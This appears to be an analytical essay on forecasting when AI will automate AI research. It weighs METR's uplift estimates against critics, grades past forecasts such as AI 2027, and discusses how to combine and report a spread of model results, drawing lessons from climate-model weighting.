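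A stricter test is to predict a value before anyone measures it. If AI's contribution keeps doubling every 3.3 months, the pace from AI alone will be about 3.5 times the historical rate in May 2027, but if it keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, the pace will be 2.2 times that rate. METR's plausible range for one estimate of the total pace, 1.3 to 3, is wider than the gap between these two predictions, so a single repeat of its assessment might not show which is right.

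### Reasons to doubt the update

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but two weeks later argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that extra compute for experiments could explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as an important cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's help stays the same.

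If the effects multiply, dividing this out of the total of 1.9 would leave a factor of about 1.5 for AI and everything else. That is smaller than 1.7 but still more than Greenblatt had expected. The two causes are also hard to separate. Tadepalli expects more experiments on the grounds that companies should give researchers more compute when AI makes them more productive. If so, AI would be indirectly responsible for some of the extra compute.

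His objection to the reported uplift is harder to answer. By his calculations, if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experiment compute than its best AI models. He doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep the newest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x for each researcher and 1.10x to 1.12x for overall progress.

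The survey compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. It also covers a different company. Even so, 1.3 and 12 are far too different to average, and a multiverse should include both.

Google DeepMind's progress is another reason for doubt. Its published figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic, yet its newest models have largely caught up on public benchmarks. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI's help with research does not yet determine which company leads, though he accepts that the companies' unreleased models may be further apart.

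*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave the best AI systems an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

A constant gap of that size would delay any given internal horizon by seven doublings, or 28 months at four months per doubling, but would not change the growth rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which is the more serious challenge. However, four months is a short period for estimating a trend, and the comparison uses almost no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

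Not all of Anthropic's own staff credited AI either. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named hiring as the largest factor or one of the two largest. Another researcher favoured a factor unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it, so readers cannot judge how important it was.

A general speed-up in the field is another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several trend curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. In April, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their arrival could not easily explain METR's result, because the earlier period in METR's comparison already includes it. But the acceleration shows that a new method can raise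 the growth rate of AI ability without AI doing more of the research.

METR's estimate for Anthropic, even if correct, covers only progress towards automating AI research. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines often expect the delay to come later, when AI has to learn work outside AI research and suitable data are scarce. METR's report has no evidence on that stage. In the filtered model, the faster pace continues into that stage because the equations treat the later milestones as further results of the same research.

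Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people had updated too much on one report, and noted that small changes in an accelerating trend can greatly shift the dates it predicts. He also thought people should have updated earlier, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. A forecaster who waits for a single striking result will make large jumps even if the evidence has been building gradually.

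### How earlier forecasts did

The *AI 2027* scenario contained many figures that its authors could later check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the pace of progress on each prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. They revised this to about 75% in July and to a range of 70 to 90% in August.

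The grade depends on how the results are combined and what they are compared with. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66% in February, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the incorrect graph published with the scenario.

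A pace below 1 could still be consistent with the forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) depicted superhuman AI in 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. If a distribution has a long tail of late dates, progress will usually be slower than in a scenario based on the most likely year.

In August, Kokotajlo used the grade as another way to forecast AC, which would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, that measure had been behind, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. Most measures have therefore run behind the scenario, but if METR is right, AI's contribution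 to progress, which matters most for takeoff, has run ahead of it.

Other forecasters mostly predicted slower AI progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own predictions and those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders against what happened in the previous 18 months. The table combines some of his results with Lifland and Kokotajlo's. FrontierMath tests difficult mathematics, and the other two benchmarks test programming.

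| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% in September 2026 | Too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at end of 2025 | Too slow |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours | End of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 | Too slow |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's yearly revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
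| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% | Too fast |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 (*AI 2027*) | October 2025 | Too fast |

The error on mathematics was the largest. The researchers' median, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people, was almost 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

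Company leaders, by contrast, tended to predict developments too early. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

His scoring has a bias that he does not mention. He published it in October 2026, but many of the forecasts were for the end of that year. A forecast that is too slow can be proven wrong as soon as AI passes the predicted value, while one that is too fast cannot be proven wrong until its date arrives. An early count will therefore find more forecasts that were too slow. The errors on mathematics and programming are large enough that this bias probably does not explain the overall result.

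The misses also share a cause, so the seven rows are not independent tests. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, and he often chose a value halfway between it and the older trend. The faster trend continued, which made many of his forecasts too slow. A multiverse that showed the two trends separately, instead of averaging them, would have had one branch close to the outcome.

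The AI Futures Project's dates became later during 2025 and then earlier in April, August and November 2026. If forecasters have already accounted for all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in a row in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so the 2026 run is only weak evidence that the project had been updating too slowly.

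Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. This barely helps distinguish between the growth models, because even the faster ones predict that most of the acceleration will come later. In Jones and Tonetti's fast version, for example, growth does not pass 6% a year until 2030.

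## How to report the spread

In nine of the 27 forecasts built earlier from the uplift formula, the Automated Coder (AC) arrives before 2028. Reporting this share as a one-in-three chance would be misleading, because an analyst can change it without learning anything about AI. For example, one of the three options for present uplift was 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey. The analyst could change the share by adding 3.8 and 3.9, from two other ways of averaging the same answers, or by adding near-copies of the lowest option instead.

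| Options for present uplift | Forecasts | AC before 2028 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 2, 4 | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| 1.2, 2, 3.8, 3.9, 4 | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| 1.15, 1.2, 1.25, 2, 4 | 45 | 9 | 20% |

*What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, calls this mistake the "illusion of probability". Readers assume that a result is more likely to be right if more specifications produce it. But some specifications are more plausible than others, and overlapping ones can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), a formal treatment, also doesn't interpret the frequencies directly as probabilities.

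In a recent dispute in political science, the conclusion depended on which specifications were counted. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a multiverse analysis with 3.6 billion specifications. Its authors counted the statistically significant results and concluded that research in the field was not robust. Katrin Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were poorly justified and that some violated the assumptions of the statistical method. The results were more stable after she filtered most of those out. The analysis's authors replied with a more modest claim that is easier to defend, that their method lets researchers find out which decisions matter most.

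### Combining forecasts

To turn several forecasts into one probability, an analyst has to give each a weight:

P(t) = w1 × P1(t) + w2 × P2(t) + … + wn × Pn(t)

Here Pi(t) is the probability, under forecast i, that the milestone arrives by date t, and the weights add up to 1. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts from August 2026, for example, Halstead gave AC a 60% chance of arriving before January 2030, while Lifland's percentiles imply 50% and Kokotajlo's imply about 89%.

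With equal weights, the combined probability is 66%. Equal weighting is reasonable only if the forecasts are about equally credible and none is a near-copy of another. In the uplift grid, the analyst could correct for near-copies by giving each source an equal share of the weight. If 3.8, 3.9 and 4 split a third of the weight, the result returns to 33%. Even then, 33% is a probability only for someone who finds all three sources equally credible.

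Expert weights let the analyst use such judgments. Lifland and colleagues each chose weights for the three ways of anchoring AC, and gave the most to coding uplift. The experts need to be able to explain their weights, preferably before they see the dates. The weighted result is misleading when the experts all rely on the same evidence or favour the method that confirms their view. The blogger tpmorris, in *Many analyses*, would like to give more weight to analyses with more plausible assumptions, but expects that putting numbers on plausibility would start an endless argument. That argument is sometimes unnecessary. Doubling Kokotajlo's weight raises the combined probability from 66% to 72%, and doubling Lifland's lowers it to 62%, so a reader who needs only a rough figure can use any of these weightings.

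Weights can also depend on how well each model predicted past observations. Bayesian model averaging does this with Bayes' rule, as in the earlier reweighting of the uplift grid. Stacking instead uses the weights that make the combined forecast best predict observations not used to fit the models.

The two methods can give quite different answers. Suppose model A gives AI progress an 80% chance of beating a target in any quarter, while model B gives it 20%. Progress beats the target in 6 of the next 10 quarters. Starting from equal weights, Bayesian model averaging gives A 94% of the weight and forecasts a 76% chance for the following quarter. Stacking gives A two thirds of the weight and forecasts 60%. If progress beats the target in 60 of 100 quarters, Bayesian model averaging puts almost all the weight on A and forecasts 80%, while stacking still forecasts 60%.

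Bayesian model averaging goes wrong here because it assumes that one of the models is right, when A is only slightly less wrong than B. Stacking avoids that assumption but needs enough observations to estimate the weights, and there are very few so far for AI timelines. Even a model that predicts next year's pace of progress well may be wrong about how much progress the milestone requires.

The remaining option is to use no weights and report only the bounds. Linde and colleagues trace this approach to the economist Edward Leamer, whose extreme bounds analysis of 1983 looked for the smallest and largest estimates any specification could give. Charles Manski, also an economist, argues for bounds in his work on "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates a bill's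 ten-year effect on the deficit as a single number. Manski recommends starting with the range that follows from weak assumptions and then showing how each stronger assumption narrows it.

The uplift grid can be reported in this way:

| Assumptions accepted | Months from August 2026 to AC |
|---|---|
| Only that each input is one of the listed options | 5.5 to 58 |
| Present uplift is 2 | 11 to 40 |
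| Uplift minus one also doubles every 5 months | 16 to 25 |
| AC also requires an uplift of 20 | 21 |

Near-copies of an option can't distort bounds the way they distort shares. Adding 3.8 and 3.9, for example, leaves both ends of the range unchanged. But a single indefensible option can make the range much wider, and the truth may still fall outside it. The November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's pace was outside the range for this grid.

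If each specification gives a distribution instead of one date, the analyst can plot a p-box, which shows the lowest and highest cumulative probability across specifications at each date. For January 2030, the three August forecasts would give a range of 50% to 89%. A p-box keeps the uncertainty within each forecast separate from the disagreement between forecasts.

### What climate scientists found

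Climate scientists have much more experience combining models that resemble each other. Since 1995, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has collected simulations from research centres around the world. A centre may contribute several versions of one model, and centres also share components or write similar code, as *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) explains. Treating models with shared components as independent can give too much weight to some groups, according to *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017).

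That paper divides the models' error into a part common to all of them and a part unique to each. Averaging reduces only the second part. For example, if the shared error in models of AI timelines is typically two years and each model's own error is typically three, one model is off by about 3.6 years and the average of 100 models is still off by about two.

*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) dealt with the most obvious copies by sorting 51 simulations into 37 model families. The main analysis used one simulation picked at random from each family. Another analysis kept all 51 but adjusted the weights so that a family got no extra weight for having several simulations. The two approaches gave similar results.

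They then weighted the families by how well each matched observed temperatures from 2016 to 2024, and estimated the warming caused by each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had put it at 0.45°C, with a 90% range of 0.27 to 0.63°C, after excluding models it judged extreme and weighting the rest equally. Jiang and colleagues got a higher average and a narrower range, and their method gave well-calibrated predictions for held-out data.

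Weighting does not always move the result in that direction. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, found less projected warming when they weighted the same generation of models by performance and independence. The two studies use different methods and make different comparisons, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they show that "weighted by past performance" is too vague a description, because the analyst still has to choose which performance to measure and how.

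Jiang and colleagues describe earlier work in which Bayesian model averaging reduced uncertainty more than other methods but was also the most sensitive to its inputs. Another study chose weights to make the models match the IPCC's ranges for climate sensitivity. If an AI forecaster similarly chose weights to make the combined forecast match expert opinion, the agreement would not be evidence for the forecast or the opinion.

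Many climate scientists still weight models equally, a practice called "model democracy", despite growing evidence that it is not the best approach. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) notes that the ranking of models changes considerably from one climate variable to another, and that there is still no consensus on how to use present observations to constrain projections. AI forecasters are in a weaker position because nobody has yet observed the arrival of AC, whereas climate scientists can compare their models with new temperatures every year.

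Sorting models into families is the part of this work that AI forecasters can most easily copy. Cotra's, Davidson's and Epoch AI's models all base the compute requirement on the brain, while METR's model is a simplification of the AI Futures Model. Weighting the five models equally would give the brain-based approach 60% of the total, and weighting the two families equally would give it 50%. The families also overlap, because several of the models use similar equations for research, so counting them as two independent opinions may still be an overcount.

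### What to display

The simplest chart of a multiverse is a density plot, a smooth curve that is highest where results are most common. Readers can easily mistake it for a probability distribution, which the analyst should be trying to prevent. It also doesn't show the analytic choices behind the results. Linde and colleagues redrew the hurricane study with 144 specifications and then with all 1,728, and the density plot barely changed apart from the shape of the curve.

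A specification curve of the uplift grid would mark the choices behind each forecast underneath the results. The marks would show that six of the nine earliest forecasts use a present uplift of 4 and none uses 1.2, while six of the nine latest use a doubling time of 8 months and none uses 3.5 months. The marks become unreadable with more choices. Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only 250 of their 1,728 hurricane results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) keeps its curves legible by marking only the three choices that most often overturn the published finding.

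In *Visualizing vastness*, Krähmer and Young (2026) suggest a chart that includes all the specifications, with a density plot above a heat map of how common each option is at each level of the result. Linde and colleagues object that the density plot still looks like a probability distribution, and that the heat map gives the most space to choices with many options, whether or not those choices matter. They propose a decision tree instead. An algorithm repeatedly splits the results by whichever choice best separates high results from low ones, then removes the splits that explain little.

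Applied to the uplift grid, this method first separates the forecasts with a present uplift of 1.2 from the rest, and then splits both groups by doubling time. The four resulting groups account for 77% of the variance:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Forecasts | Range (months) | Average (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 | 3.5 or 5 months | 12 | 5.5 to 25 | 14 |
| 2 or 4 | 8 months | 6 | 13 to 40 | 27 |
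| 1.2 | 3.5 or 5 months | 6 | 19 to 36 | 27 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 3 | 44 to 58 | 52 |

The two middle groups have the same average for different reasons. One assumes that AI already helps a lot but improves slowly, and the other assumes that it helps little now but improves quickly. A density plot would merge them, even though a good measurement of present uplift could rule one out. The tree cannot show whether an option is defensible, and it leaves out choices with little effect, so the analyst should still publish the full list.

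A report should give separate results for each structural choice. In the earlier example with an infinite required time horizon, the model never reached AC when doubling times stayed constant, but reached it in 70 months when they shrank. Averaging the two results would not give a useful forecast. Readers can do more with both results and the reasons for believing in each kind of growth.

A report needs to include runs in which the milestone never arrives or falls beyond the last year simulated. Suppose that 60% of a model's runs reach the milestone by 2035, 20% reach it later and 20% never do. Leaving out the last group raises the apparent probability of arrival by 2035 from 60% to 75% and makes the median arrival date earlier. An average date cannot include runs without a date, so it is better to report the median and the share of runs that never reach the milestone.

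For forecasts that cover both timelines and takeoff, a scatter plot can show whether early AC goes with fast takeoff. Each run is a point, with the date of AC on the horizontal axis and the years from AC to superintelligence on the vertical axis. Runs that reach superintelligence on the same date lie on a diagonal line.

Finally, the analyst can report the smallest change that would reverse the headline. Kokotajlo's medians put AC in May 2028. The claim "AC arrives before 2029" stops being true if any one of these changes is made:

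| Input | Kokotajlo's median | Value at which AC slips to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 2 | 1.37 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 6.7 months |
| Uplift at AC | 20 | 53 |

Combining smaller changes, to a present uplift of 1.6 and a doubling time of 5.8 months, also moves AC into January 2029. Readers can use these numbers to judge the headline against their own beliefs about the inputs, without having to agree on a probability for each one.

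### Adjustments for what the model leaves out

Most published AI forecasts are not pure model output. The change that Lifland made to his median in December 2025 is one of several adjustments by him and his colleagues:

| Forecast of AC | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's median, December 2025 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland's 90th percentile, December 2025 | 2062 | 2085 |
| Kokotajlo's median, December 2025 | 2029 | 2030 |
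| Halstead's probability before 2030, August 2026 | 70% | 60% |
| Halstead's probability before 2035, August 2026 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

Forecasters have good reason to adjust a model's distribution, because it covers uncertainty about the model's inputs but not mistakes in its equations, like those in the *AI 2027* model. Lifland made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes in the new model because it was better tested.

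Adjustments are risky because they can be any size and readers cannot rerun them. Kokotajlo's intuition in December 2025 was that AC was at most five years away. He mostly deferred to the model, added a year for caution, and mentioned private information that pointed towards earlier dates. These may all be sensible, but a reader who sees only "2030" cannot tell which one to dispute.

A clear report would give the model's result first, then each adjustment with its size and reason, and then the final forecast. Some adjustments can be built into the model. A shortage of training data, for example, could be an input with its own range, but any adjustment for unknown mistakes will always have to be made outside the model. Publishing both forecasts also lets readers score them separately later and see whether the forecaster's judgment improved on the model.

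Halstead's August adjustment shows how to do this without losing information. He reweighted the model's runs until they matched his own probabilities for AC. By his rounded figures, runs with AC before 2030 would keep about 0.86 of their weight (60/70), runs with AC from 2030 to 2034 would keep all of it, and runs with later AC would count double. Each run still has its own takeoff, so the reweighting preserves the link between arrival and takeoff, which changing the two distributions separately would have broken.

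He also adjusted takeoff. The model does not include AI's help with making chips, so he capped the time from AC to AI that matches top experts. He drew the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no cap. To allow for delays missing from the equations, he gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for the same period. These numbers are guesses, but readers can see and replace them.

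### Scenarios, broad timelines or one probability

People also disagree about how decision-makers should use a wide spread. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to construct scenarios. Their best argument is that defence planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. Arguing about whether advanced AI has a 20% or a 40% chance of arriving by some date could use up the time available for preparing.

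Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them revise their plans. Their suggested triggers include AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers need to be defined as carefully as milestones. METR assumed that AI could already do 25 to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. The second trigger could therefore have been close then, or still far away if "substantially automating" means doing the work without supervision.

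Scenario planning still requires rough judgments of probability. No government can prepare for everything, so it has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should have a wide distribution over AI timelines, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

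He illustrates the risk of planning around one date with a forecast that Kokotajlo made before the November update. It gave AI that matches top experts a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Under this forecast, someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely of these periods, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

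Ord wants society as a whole to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, when society would be least prepared, while some people work on projects that take years to have an effect. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so a book started now would probably have its effect before transformative AI arrives. However, a broad distribution does not by itself settle how to divide effort between hedging and long-term projects, and it is only as reliable as the forecasts used to produce it.

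A third view, from decision theory, is that anyone who has to act needs one probability for each event that matters. Suppose that preparing for AC before 2030 costs $30 million and prevents a loss of $50 million if AC arrives by then. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability is above 60%. The August forecasts range from 50% to 89%, so the range doesn't settle whether to prepare, but the equally weighted average of 66% favors preparing. Someone who declines to choose a probability must still either prepare or not, and so acts as if it were above or below 60%.

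One alternative is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. If the true probability is 50%, preparing wastes $5 million on average. If it is 89%, failing to prepare loses $14.5 million on average. The rule therefore favours preparing. But a defender of single probabilities can reply that, with two options like these, the rule always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, 69.5%, a probability that nobody has argued for.

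This is a strong argument for forming a probability, though not for publishing only that number. If preparation cost $10 million, the threshold would be 20%, and all three forecasters would agree to prepare, so combining their forecasts would not change their decision. Readers with different costs have different thresholds, and they need the range of forecasts to see whether the disagreement affects them. The argument is also compatible with broad timelines, because Ord objects to summarising a distribution with one date. But the probability has to be somebody's considered belief, so a share of specifications can't be used in its place.

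### A checklist, applied to one forecast

The table applies eight reporting standards to Lifland and colleagues' August 2026 forecast for AC, one of the most openly documented in the field.

| A good report would | August 2026 forecast |
|---|---|
| Define the milestone and state the conditions | Meets this. It defines AC and assumes development as fast as is technically feasible. |
| List the options and the reasons for them, chosen before seeing results | Mostly. It explains the main inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift values. |
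| Show results separately for each structure | Partly. Readers can view the uplift, revenue and time-horizon versions separately, but all three share the rest of the model. |
| Explain any weights | Meets this. It gives reasons for putting the most weight on uplift. |
| Include late arrival and no arrival | Partly. The percentiles extend to 2070, but the stated condition excludes delays caused by governments. |
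| Show arrival and takeoff together | Partly. Halstead's method keeps the link, but the forecasters present a separate distribution for each milestone. |
| Separate model output from judgment and give the smallest change that reverses the headline | Half of this. It describes the adjustments but leaves readers to find the reversing change on the website. |
| Have outsiders test the model and score past forecasts | Lacks this. The forecasters grade their own earlier scenario. |

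The smallest change that reverses a conclusion would be the easiest missing item to add, since the simple uplift formula gives it in one line. Independent testing would take more work. Sarma and colleagues want open sensitivity analyses. They also want groups with no ties to the AI companies to challenge models' assumptions and compare predictions with outcomes, as happens in climate science and economic forecasting.

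The shared structure is the most serious gap, because Lifland and colleagues listed the model's equations among the possible causes of their November surprise. Another group would have to model the same milestone with different equations to measure how much the forecast depends on that choice.
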